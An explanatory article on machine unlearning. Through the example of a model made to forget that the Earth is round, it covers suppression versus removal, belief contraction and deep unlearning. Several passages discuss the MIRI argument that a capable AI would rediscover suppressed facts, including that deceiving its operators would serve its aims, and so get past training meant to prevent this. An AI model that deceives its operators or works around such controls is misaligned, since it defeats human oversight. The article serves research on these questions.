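# Removing a Belief from an AI System While Keeping the Science That Leads to It

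## What does it mean to remove a belief from an AI system?

Removing a belief from an AI system means changing the system so that it no longer treats a particular proposition as true. Here, a model believes a proposition if it states it, uses it in reasoning and defends it when challenged, whether or not the model is conscious. Most research on this problem is called machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows specific knowledge, without retraining it from the start. A harder problem is whether a system can lose one belief, such as that the Earth is round, and still keep the trigonometry, astronomy and spectroscopy (the study of light by its wavelengths) from which it could work that belief out again.

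People want to remove beliefs from AI systems for quite different reasons. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute the point. Copyright holders want models to stop reproducing their characters. Safety researchers want models that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. A model trained on a scientific paper that was later retracted may keep repeating the finding. The Earth example comes from a more speculative source, *Truth and Advantage*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. One conceivable way to stop an AI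 from deceiving its operators is to keep it from noticing that deception would serve its aims, and the essay compares this to keeping it from noticing that the world is round.

### Where a fact sits in a language model

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of small processing units, called neurons. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between neurons, and a large model has billions of them. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that came next more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers.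 Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them work out answers they cannot simply recall.

A model learns that the Earth is round through many small adjustments to its weights, made as it trains on geography textbooks, travel writing and physics problems. The rest of the training text adjusts the same weights. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that a model often holds more facts than it has neurons, so a single neuron must serve several facts, while one fact can be spread across many neurons. A model therefore has no equivalent of a database row that someone can delete.

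Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two models with about 8 billion weights each complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At chosen layers, they replaced the internal signals for Merkel's name with signals from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer, so disabling one set may not remove the fact.

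Some evidence points the other way. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond steadily to one person or place across different questions. They found one for Barack Obama in the model Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified its signal, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular people and places, 131 had a neuron that passed this kind of test, though the effects were weaker in the six other models. But such a neuron gives access to everything the model knows about Obama, not to a single fact. If a model had a neuron for "Earth", disrupting it would affect recall of Earth's oceans and orbit as well as its shape.

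Ordinary language models don't store each fact in a separate place where it can be found and deleted, so a model that does has to be designed that way from the start. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that keeps its facts in an external memory and forgets them when their entries are deleted. It was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After the deletions, a statistical test did not detect a difference between its answers about the forgotten authors and those of a model never trained on them, and it kept its other abilities.

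### Recall, re-derivation and use

A model can do three separate things with a fact. It can recall the fact directly from its weights when asked, re-derive it by reasoning from other knowledge or new evidence, or use it in a task whose answer never mentions it.

If engineers train a model to answer "I don't know" whenever someone asks what shape the Earth has, and the model loses only the stored answer, it still has everything it needs to work the answer out. A user might tell it that at noon on midsummer's day the Sun is directly over Syene, in southern Egypt, while an upright pole in Alexandria, about 800 kilometres to the north, casts a shadow at an angle of 7.2 degrees. If the Sun is so distant that its rays arrive parallel, the two cities' verticals must differ by that angle, which is one fiftieth of a circle, so the full circle is about 50 × 800, or 40,000 kilometres. Eratosthenes reasoned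 this way in the third century BC, and MIRI chose his calculation to illustrate how a capable AI might recover the fact. The calculation depends on knowing that the Sun is distant, because the same shadows would fit a flat Earth with a nearby Sun.

The same model could also keep using the fact. If asked for the flight distance from London to Tokyo and given their coordinates, it could apply the standard formula for distances on a sphere. The formula gives the right answer only because the Earth is round, but the model can apply it without using the word "round".

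There is some evidence that models hold geography in this unspoken form. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fed landmark names to the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fitted a simple linear function from its internal signals to points in three-dimensional space. On landmarks left out of the fitting, the average error was 535 miles, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. *How does a blind model see the earth* describes a cruder method, which asks a model whether each of many evenly spaced coordinates is land or water and draws a world map from the one-word answers. These results are only suggestive. One reader of the globe post suspected that statistics about which place names occur together would give a similar result. Also, jacob_drori chose the globe as the target, so the fit is better evidence that the signals carry location than that they carry curvature. Still, training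 a model never to say "the Earth is round" might leave this geographic information intact.

Even when a model stops stating a fact, its weights may still hold it. This is suppression, whereas removal takes the fact out of the weights, and asking about the fact directly often doesn't reveal which has happened. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, where the father of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. After unlearning with one method, the model answered a direct question about him with gibberish, but it still answered "civil engineer" when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". Across a set of such indirect questions, that method cut leakage by only 6.7 per cent relative to the untouched model, and a method that screens incoming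 questions cut it by 11.2 per cent. One explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), is that the part of the network that turns internal signals into words can become insensitive to a fact while earlier layers still encode it.

A different wording was enough to make the model produce the civil engineer again, without any reasoning. But even if a belief were genuinely removed, a model could still derive it again. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

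### Four kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention is to block outputs. A filter around the model checks questions or draft answers and stops those that touch the subject, leaving the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter for Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the knowledge stays somewhere in the system. Unlearning changes the weights after training. It is often meant to remove knowledge, but according to Bogen and colleagues, most of the methods used on generative models in effect suppress it.

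Developers can also replace the belief with a false one. In synthetic document finetuning, they train the model further on many generated documents that present the false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, as fact. Data filtering happens earlier than any of these methods, when developers leave material on the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it directly.

### The unlearning objective

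An engineer who sets out to unlearn something begins with two collections of examples. The forget set contains the knowledge that should go, and the retain set contains examples on which performance should stay. For the Earth, the forget set might hold questions and answers about the planet's shape, and the retain set might hold trigonometry exercises, star charts and a good deal of ordinary prose. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, written θ, to make one number as small as possible:

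total loss(θ) = forget loss(θ; forget set) + λ × retain loss(θ; retain set)

*LEAF-OPD* (2026) gives this as the general form of the problem, and different methods use different losses in it. A loss is a score for bad behaviour. The forget loss is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is high when the model does badly on what it should keep. The engineer chooses λ (lambda), which sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

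*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) spells out the simplest choice of losses, which uses logarithms of probabilities. The forget loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original answer, and the retain loss is the negative of the same quantity for the retain set. If the probability of "round" falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the forget loss falls from about −0.1 to −4.6. Reducing the probability further to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6, although the model had in practice stopped saying "round" long before. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, training keeps changing the weights to reduce the forget loss. Only the retain loss or stopping early limits these changes.

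The value of λ matters when the same change of weights lowers one loss and raises the other. If separate weights held the knowledge of the Earth's shape and the knowledge of trigonometry, an algorithm could minimize both losses, and the value of λ would hardly matter. Where training settles, the gradient of the forget loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) equals −λ times the gradient of the retain loss, so the two pull in opposite directions and balance. With a small λ, the model forgets the Earth's shape and perhaps some trigonometry with it, and with a large λ it may keep both. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) shows this tradeoff by running a method at a series of such settings and plotting what the model still knows of the forget set against what it still knows of the rest. Changing λ only moves the model along this curve, so getting a better curve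 requires a better method.

It can also be hard to decide which facts belong in the retain set and which in the forget set. In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase gives the example of unlearning who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. It is unclear whether the model should also change its count of how many men have held the office, or its answer on who was deputy prime minister that year. The two sets don't cover such related facts unless someone has put them in, and people will disagree about where they belong. The same problem arises with many facts related to the Earth's shape, such as that a ship sailing away disappears hull first. Putting that observation in the retain set leaves the model a clue to the curvature, but putting it in the forget set removes something any sailor can see. Hase would rather treat unlearning as a case of belief revision, the study of how a reasoner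 should give up one belief and adjust the others to fit.

### The retrained model as the standard of success

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the model with one that never saw the forget set. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) defines the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, and the unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch on the retain set. Meeting this standard takes more than suppressing the deleted content. If the deleted documents had taught the model a falsehood, a retrained model would hold whatever the other documents support. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) found that some unlearning algorithms erase the falsehood without restoring the earlier knowledge. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, which is why researchers study unlearning, but a retrained model is a workable standard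 of comparison in small experiments.

This standard suits someone who wants particular documents out of a model, but it measures the wrong thing for someone who wants a belief out. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason. They cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. A more thorough search for copies might have prevented this. Their chemistry example is worse, because formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from an ordinary high-school curriculum even if the training data contains no copy of them.

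The Earth's shape resembles the chemistry case. Someone could remove every document that states the shape but keep those containing time zones, eclipse tables, satellite orbits and measurements of noon shadows at Alexandria. A model trained on the remaining documents might have no stored answer to recall but still be able to work one out. An unlearned model that matched it perfectly would pass the test despite having the same ability. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter requirement, called deep unlearning, under which the target fact must no longer follow, by a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains.

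## Why might a capable AI work out again a fact it was made to forget?

Deep unlearning of the Earth's shape would be difficult because so many other facts imply it. Soares's essay builds a general argument on this. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, restate it in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers might get a simple AI to believe in a flat Earth, but this belief would become harder to maintain as the AI got better at working things out. Soares imagines a system that is only trying to find out what sort of world it is in, using the same methods it uses for everything else. The argument doesn't assume that the AI resents or resists its developers.

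### The flat-Earth argument

The argument starts from the claim that truths are connected, so that a false belief about one thing conflicts with true beliefs about many others. Yudkowsky made the general point in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), where he imagined showing a geologist a pebble and lying about which beach it came from. The type of rock and the wear on its surface depend on where the pebble has been, so a geologist might catch a lie that would seem safe to anyone else.

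Some truths are much more closely connected than others. In *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and claims to have found it on a beach. A geologist then pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would have worked, though a pebble from a mountain would have given the liar away. Yudkowsky also accepts that some connections are too weak to be useful. A penny on Earth exerts a tiny pull on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell from looking at the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails. At the other extreme, the Earth's shape affects noon shadows, the view of distant ships and which stars are visible.

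Capable systems also have general tools for finding such connections, including trigonometry and the habit of looking for the reason when something doesn't fit. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Mercury, whose orbit differed very slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. That discrepancy helped Einstein show that the theory was wrong, and the discrepancies between a flat Earth and ordinary observation are far larger.

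Developers could try to train the AI out of using these tools, but that would make it much less useful. An AI without trigonometry can't survey a field or work out the forces in a roof, tasks that have nothing to do with the shape of the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares add that hiding shadows, tides and hurricanes from an AI would also cripple it.

A more careful plan would be to catch the belief while it is forming. Training changes a model gradually, so a model that is sure the Earth is round might once have been slightly inclined to think so, and developers could train against that inclination. Soares replies that there may never be such a stage. Before the belief, the model has a clumsy grasp of trigonometry and shadows, a rough map that includes Alexandria and Syene, and some ability to combine ideas from different fields. Each can improve gradually, and none is a belief about the Earth's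 shape. Once the model has them all, it can put them together in a single step, so developers watching for early signs of the belief might see nothing until the model already held it.

Blocking one line of reasoning leaves others open. If developers somehow prevented the model from drawing conclusions from shadows, it could still work out that the Earth is round from the stars or the distances between cities. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future neuroscience that could stop a person's brain from forming the thought that the Earth is round. A clever person might still notice that the Earth isn't flat, and that something was preventing them from finishing the thought.

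Soares extends the argument from truths to advantages. He claims that an AI trained never to exploit a useful fact, such as the fact that deceiving its operators would serve its aims, would eventually find ways of looking at its situation that the training did not cover. He says he asserts this parallel "without much defense".

### The regeneration test

The argument applies much more to some beliefs than to others. Yudkowsky's older essay *Truly Part of You* suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to ask whether a person could work out a belief again after forgetting it. Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to ask the physicist again. If someone deletes "seven plus six is thirteen" from a program that only looks up sums in a table, the program can't recover it, but a program that can add could calculate it again.

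Yudkowsky makes the test stricter by imagining that he has forgotten more. If he forgot every proof of Pythagoras's theorem, he thinks he could prove it again. If he forgot the theorem too, he is less confident that he would notice there was anything to prove. But he thinks he could calculate the long side of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 if someone told him that its length could be calculated. He leaves open whether he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof.

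He meant this as a check on a person's own understanding, but it also indicates which facts are likely to stay deleted. The TOFU benchmark includes an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer. Because that detail is made up, a model that has lost it and every passage that hints at it can't work it out again, however intelligent the model is. But a model can work out the Earth's shape from facts that nobody would think of deleting. A method that succeeds completely on invented biographies may therefore fail to remove the Earth's shape.

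In the triangle example, someone has to give a hint by saying that the answer can be calculated. A user who asks an AI what some shadow measurements imply about the Earth gives it a similar hint. An AI that comes across the same measurements while designing a sunshade would have to raise the question itself.

### What two shadows can show

Eratosthenes's own account of his measurement has not survived, so historians rely on a summary by Cleomedes, who wrote an astronomy textbook some centuries later. According to *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes* (Carman and Evans, 2015), Cleomedes puts Syene and Alexandria on the same north-south line, 5,000 stadia apart. The American Physical Society's *June, ca. 240 B.C. Eratosthenes Measures the Earth* reports that camel caravans wandered too much to give a reliable distance, so Eratosthenes hired professional surveyors to walk the route.

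With the midsummer shadow of 7.2 degrees at Alexandria and a distant Sun, the result in his units is:

circumference = (360 ÷ 7.2) × 5,000 = 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia

This calculation gives the size of a round Earth, but it doesn't prove that the Earth is round, which Eratosthenes assumed, as The Math Doctors' *Eratosthenes Measures the Earth* makes clear. He had good reason to, because Aristotle had already argued for a spherical Earth, and Ohio State University's *Astronomy 161* lecture notes describe it as the central assumption of every later philosopher of the classical era. Soares is too hasty in writing as though the shadows at Alexandria and Syene would reveal both the roundness and the circumference. An AI that had lost the belief that the Earth is round would also have lost the assumption Eratosthenes started from.

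Suppose instead that the Earth is flat. Upright poles in the two cities are then parallel, and the pole at Alexandria casts a shadow because the Sun is close by, directly above Syene. The Sun, Syene and Alexandria form a right-angled triangle with a base of 5,000 stadia, so:

height of the Sun = 5,000 ÷ tan 7.2° = 5,000 ÷ 0.1263 ≈ 39,600 stadia

Both worlds give the same two shadows. Ancient Chinese astronomers, who took the Earth to be flat, used shadows to find the height of the sky. *A Chinese Eratosthenes of the Flat Earth* (1976), by the historian Christopher Cullen, examines one such method in a text from about 120 BC. The University of Maryland's *Zhou bi suan jing Problem Set* covers another, from the *Zhou bi suan jing*, a collection of Chinese astronomy and mathematics from roughly the same period. This method uses a pole 8 chi tall and a rule that the noon shadow changes by one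 cun, a tenth of a chi, for every thousand li north or south. When the shadow is 6 chi long, the Sun must be overhead at a place 60,000 li to the south. The Sun's height is then 60,000 × 8/6, or 80,000 li. The reasoning is valid, and the answer is wrong only because the Earth isn't flat and the rule about shadows is false.

Worlds in between also fit the two Greek shadows. Many ancient writers give Eratosthenes's result for the Earth's circumference as 252,000 stadia, and Carman and Evans show that this figure follows from a finite distance to the Sun that ancient sources attribute to him. A nearer Sun accounts for part of the 7.2 degrees, so the ground between the cities must curve less and the Earth must be larger. With that circumference, the curve of the ground accounts for about 7.14 degrees and the Sun's nearness for the other 0.06. The closer the Sun is, the larger the Earth must be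 to fit the shadows, and if the Sun is 39,600 stadia away, the Earth must be flat.

A measurement in a third city can show whether the Earth is round or flat, if the city is far enough away. A city 25,000 stadia north of Syene would be about 4,000 kilometres away on the usual conversion, at roughly the latitude of St Petersburg. On a globe with a distant Sun, its noon shadow on the same day makes an angle of 25,000/250,000 × 360, or 36 degrees. On a flat Earth with the Sun 39,600 stadia up, the tangent of the angle is 25,000/39,600, which makes the angle about 32.3 degrees. A pole one metre tall would cast a shadow of 73 centimetres on the globe and 63 centimetres on the flat Earth.

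FlatEarth.ws' *The Eratosthenes Experiment* explains that on a flat Earth, the length of a shadow grows in proportion to the distance from the place where the Sun is overhead, and on a globe it doesn't. The difference is slight over short distances. At 10,000 stadia, the shadow angles expected on a flat Earth and on a globe differ by only about 0.2 degrees, which a careless observer could easily miss. So to work out the Earth's shape from shadows, an AI needs measurements from places far apart, and it needs to think of comparing a globe with a flat Earth.

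### Other routes to the same fact

Shadows are only one source of evidence, and the others call for different knowledge.

| Evidence | What a reasoner needs in order to use it |
|---|---|
| The Earth's shadow on the Moon always has a round edge | An understanding of what causes lunar eclipses, and the ability to picture the shadows of solid objects |
| A departing ship's hull disappears before its mast | Good eyesight or a telescope, and the knowledge that light travels in nearly straight lines |
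| Some stars are visible in one city and not in another further north | Records from different latitudes, and simple geometry |
| The distances between four distant cities don't fit on a flat map | A table of distances and a pair of compasses |
| Flight times between many pairs of cities | Statistics, in particular non-linear regression |

The eclipse argument, which looks the simplest, works only if the observer knows that the shadow on the Moon is the Earth's. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that only a sphere casts a disc-shaped shadow from every angle, while a flat disc would sometimes cast a narrow one. But Morgan (2016), in *A sphere unto itself*, describes a Chinese theory in which the sky lies above the Earth like an umbrella. Its supporters explained eclipses of the Moon by yin and yang, so they would not have connected the curved edge on the Moon with the Earth's shape.

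Observations of stars are harder to reconcile with a flat Earth than two noon shadows are. Cleomedes reports that the bright star Canopus just touches the horizon at Rhodes but stands a quarter of a zodiac sign, or 7.5 degrees, above it at Alexandria, further south. A flat-Earth theorist can explain the shadows by assuming the Sun is close, but no distance to Canopus would explain why it is on the horizon in one city and well above it in the other. On a flat plain, if light travels in straight lines, any star above the ground is above the horizon everywhere.

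Distances between cities matter most for a language model, because its training text is full of them and it needs no new observations. Yudkowsky and Soares mention someone noticing that the distances between three cities "don't act like a triangle should", but three distances aren't enough, since one can always draw three cities to scale on flat paper. The forum thread *Proof that the world is not flat* quotes the physicist Anthony Zee, who starts with Paris, Berlin and Barcelona and shows that adding Rome makes it impossible to draw a flat map to scale.

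The error in a flat map is small for cities in Europe and large across an ocean. The blog mezzacotta lists the six distances between Auckland, Tokyo, Los Angeles and Honolulu. A flat map drawn from five of them puts Honolulu 3,686 kilometres from Los Angeles, but the true distance is 4,113 kilometres. All six distances fit on a sphere of the right size.

Flight times also work, though they are noisier. The University of Zurich describes a method by the statistician Michael Wolf and his colleagues, who wrote a formula for distance that includes the Earth's curvature as an unknown number, with zero meaning a flat Earth. They then found the value that best matched the durations of flights between pairs of cities, which was practically identical to the accepted value. To block this route, a developer would have to remove airline timetables or regression, neither of which seems at first to have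 much to do with the shape of the Earth.

### Concessions and objections

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a dataset in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape might produce a version of ChatGPT that really believes the Earth is flat. They also assume that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build a very capable mind with this one false belief, but they claim that developers are unlikely to manage it with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI safety in general in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He writes that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

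Part of the argument can be checked without experiments on AI. A round Earth follows geometrically from noon shadows in distant places, the stars and the distances between cities, and one can ask case by case what implies other facts. Logic is enough to work out which premises must be removed to block a given deduction. But the argument also makes empirical claims about AI systems: that a model with the tools will combine them, that training against an inference damages the tools, that the belief can appear without visible warning, and that these problems get worse as models improve. In 2023, Soares expected that researchers could already show an AI using techniques from one field to discover facts in another, "probably" with ChatGPT, but neither his essay nor the supplement reports such a test.

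One reason for doubt is that people seem able to isolate a false belief. An engineer can reject evolution and still design sound bridges. Yudkowsky argues in *Dark Side Epistemology*, however, that protecting a false belief tends to damage the beliefs around it. Someone who denies that humans evolved would have to deny many facts about the human body, so it is easier to reject the theory of evolution. To defend that, they start to redefine the scientific term "theory", and a dispute about one fact ends up affecting their rules of reasoning. He also imagines a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage and, when asked for evidence, decides that beliefs about dragons don't need any.

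This answer works best for a belief that is often challenged. If designing a bridge never raises the question of evolution, the engineer never has to choose between the two. Yudkowsky says that a false belief needn't do lasting harm if its holder drops it on discovering the mistake, and that the danger lies in beliefs people feel bound to protect. If developers want a flat-Earth belief to last, it would have to be protected in this way. How much damage it did would then depend on the AI's work. An AI that drafts employment contracts might never encounter the problem, but one that plans satellite orbits would face it constantly. Soares complains that people who hope an AI will know the Earth is round but never use that fact tend to suggest, in effect, that it should put satellites into geosynchronous orbit.

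A model might also never encounter the right evidence, or might encounter it and fail to draw the conclusion. The history of Chinese astronomy strengthens this objection. Cullen's thesis, *Cosmographical discussions in China from early times up to the T'ang Dynasty*, describes how scholars had come to see the heavens as a sphere by about AD 100 while still taking the Earth to be flat. In the 720s, the Buddhist monk Yixing measured noon shadows across the empire for a new calendar. Wu's *The Search for the Tang Royal Domain* (2023) recounts that Yixing rejected the old rule that shadow length changes by one cun per thousand li, but did not try to overturn the flat Earth, which remained the accepted view until the seventeenth century.

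Yixing even had one of the best clues that the Earth is round. Morgan quotes him observing that the celestial pole, the point around which the stars turn, rises steadily in the sky as one travels north. This is what should happen on a round Earth. Yixing remarked that neither of the main theories of the heavens could explain it, and then asked what good such disputes did anyone. He thought the purpose of measuring shadows was to keep the calendar and farming in step with the seasons, and he could do that without knowing the shape of the Earth. China eventually got the idea of a round Earth from European astronomy. By Yudkowsky's regeneration test, able astronomers with good instruments and the relevant observations had failed for some nine hundred years.

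They may have lacked the right hypothesis more than the ability to notice an error. A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a post by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, makes a similar point about research in general. The commenter thinks the slow part is finding a better model of the world among the enormous number of possible ones, whereas Soares, as the commenter reads him, thinks progress depends mainly on noticing where one's current model is wrong. If the commenter is right, an AI that notices something odd about noon shadows could still be far from working out that the Earth is round.

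Soares partly allows for this. He says an AI will predictably come across signs of the truth once it is in use, unless its developers choose its tasks carefully and limit its tendency to build a picture of the world. Yixing's calendar work was limited in roughly this way. But developers who want an AI to do science can't limit it like this, because they want it to try hypotheses nobody has asked it to consider. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence that a narrow system could keep a false belief than that a research system could. It also gives little idea of how long the false belief would last in a machine that can test many more hypotheses than a court astronomer.

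It is also unclear whether a language model's beliefs come from reasoning at all. Yudkowsky and Soares describe belief in a round Earth as the product of "deep gears" that have other uses too, so a scientist who forgot it would rediscover it. They argue that the world is too complicated for any capable AI to rely on a table of stored answers. Even Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't store a move for every position and had to calculate. A capable AI therefore probably has some general machinery for reasoning, but any particular belief need not come from it. A model may have read many thousands of times that the Earth is round without ever working it out.

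A belief might be easy to delete from an AI, but whether it stayed deleted would depend on what else the model could do. A model that had only learned to repeat that the Earth is round could not work it out again, like someone who knows that light is waves only because a physicist said so. But if it had also learned to reason with shadows and distances, it could lose the belief and later reach it by its own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the more an AI's beliefs come from deep mechanisms instead of memorisation, the more fragile a flat-Earth error becomes. To find out which kind of model they had, researchers could remove the belief, supply the noon shadows from three distant cities without mentioning the Earth's shape, and see whether the model concluded that the Earth is round.

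## What has to be given up to stop a fact from being deduced?

To keep a model from working out the Earth's shape again, developers have to remove both the stored answer and something the model reasons from. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied which other beliefs a reasoner must drop when it drops a particular one, and they have an exact answer for an idealised reasoner.

### Belief contraction

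The standard theory, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It treats someone's beliefs as a deductively closed set of sentences, meaning one that contains everything that follows from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). To give up a belief p, the reasoner moves to a smaller set that doesn't imply p but keeps as much of the old set as possible, which logicians call contraction. Removing only p wouldn't work, because the remaining sentences would still imply it.

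Replacing a belief also requires removing it. To believe without contradiction that the Earth is flat, a reasoner must first give up the belief that the Earth isn't flat, along with enough other beliefs that it can no longer deduce this from the rest. So developers who would rather implant a falsehood than leave a gap face the same problem.

The most disputed rule in AGM is recovery, which requires that anyone who gives up p and later accepts it again gets back every belief they lost. This seems right for someone who briefly stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, but wrong for someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and then hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader still has no reason to believe that there was both a son and a daughter. Recovery would be a nuisance for an AI developer because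 it can hold only if the reasoner keeps a conditional for each lost belief, such as "if the Earth is round, its circumference is 40,000 kilometres". A user who mentioned in passing that the Earth is round would then restore all the lost beliefs at once.

Other versions of the theory avoid this by starting from a belief base, which lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently of their other beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob deduces her vote from his beliefs that the party will support the subsidy and that she will vote for it if and only if her party does. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob no longer does. Before then, both would have given the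 same answer if asked how she would vote. The same could happen with two AI models if one has memorised the Earth's shape and the other derives it.

Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) bases contraction on p-kernels, which are sets of beliefs that together imply p but would not if any member were removed. To give up p, a reasoner must drop at least one belief from every p-kernel, since any kernel left intact still implies p. Hansson showed that this method can produce every contraction that AGM's construction allows, and some others.

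### Geometry or the observations

Suppose an AI's belief base contains geometry (g) and three observations: noon shadows in three distant cities (a), the height of the star Canopus at Rhodes and Alexandria (b), and the distances between Auckland, Tokyo, Los Angeles and Honolulu (c). Suppose also that geometry with any one of these observations implies that the Earth is round. The kernels are then {g, a}, {g, b} and {g, c}. If the AI has also stored the belief that the Earth is round, that belief must be removed in any case.

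To break all three kernels without removing more than necessary, the AI must lose either g or all of a, b and c. If it loses g, it also loses every other use of geometry. Losing the observations leaves geometry intact, but only works until the AI comes across a fourth observation, such as a table of flight times, d. Then {g, d} is a new kernel, and the AI can again deduce that the Earth is round. Even the loss of geometry may not last, because an AI that still has Euclid's axioms can prove the theorems again. In that case the axioms must be removed too.

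Real arguments have more premises, so there are more places to cut. The arguments from the shadows and the star also assume that light travels in straight lines, l, but the argument from the distances doesn't. With l included, the kernels are {g, l, a}, {g, l, b} and {g, c}, and there is a third minimal cut, {l, c}, which gives up optics and the table of distances but keeps geometry and the other two observations.

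Logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of these cuts. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first, which generally means keeping laws of nature and dropping single facts. By that standard, the AI should keep geometry and forget the observations. This is good advice for someone who has learned that p is false, because new observations are then unlikely to bring it back. But the Earth is round, so new observations will keep providing evidence for p, and the more useful the AI's laws are, the more observations it can use to prove p.

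### Degrees of belief

Unlearning might leave a model thinking that a round Earth is very unlikely, without ruling it out. Suppose that training has pushed the odds down to one in a million, and that the AI then makes several independent observations, each ten times likelier if the Earth is round than if it isn't. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds by ten each time:

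odds after n observations = 1/1,000,000 × 10ⁿ

After three observations the odds in favour of a round Earth are one to a thousand, after six they are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one. If developers had lowered the starting odds to one in a billion, the AI would have needed only three more observations to reach the same odds.

Real evidence may be weaker than this. Six shadows measured with the same crooked pole aren't independent observations. The two shadows at Syene and Alexandria leave the odds roughly unchanged, since they fit either a flat or a round Earth.

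Only a probability of exactly zero resists all evidence, because Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times any number is zero. Someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of cheese would learn nothing from astronauts who came back from the moon with cheese. If that person had to accept outright that the moon is cheese, Bayes's rule would give no answer because it would require dividing by zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

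Giving a round Earth a probability of zero can also distort the AI's other beliefs, because the AI will move towards whatever else explains the evidence. Suppose it begins 99.9 per cent sure that the Earth is flat and light travels straight, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to a flat Earth on which light bends. If each observation of a star near the horizon is ten times as likely when light bends, the two theories are about equally probable after three observations. The AI still rejects a round Earth, but it now seriously doubts that light travels straight.

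It's also unclear which probability developers would set to zero. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model can express doubt in two ways. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80 per cent, or it might give a probability of 100 per cent to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Changing one of these needn't change the other. An unlearning algorithm that cuts the probability of the word "round" to 0.0001 therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the model's confidence that the Earth is round to one in ten thousand.

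### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* defines the problem for language models in much the same way as Hansson does for beliefs. A fact is a triple, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). A rule derives new facts from old ones: if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Let K be the facts that the model knew before unlearning, U the facts that the unlearning removed, and R the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

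k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω(K \ U, R) is the deductive closure, everything that follows by the rules from the facts that are left. If the model loses only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, the unlearning is superficial, because the model still knows that Xavier Ross is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A set U is minimal if putting back any one of its members would make k deducible again.

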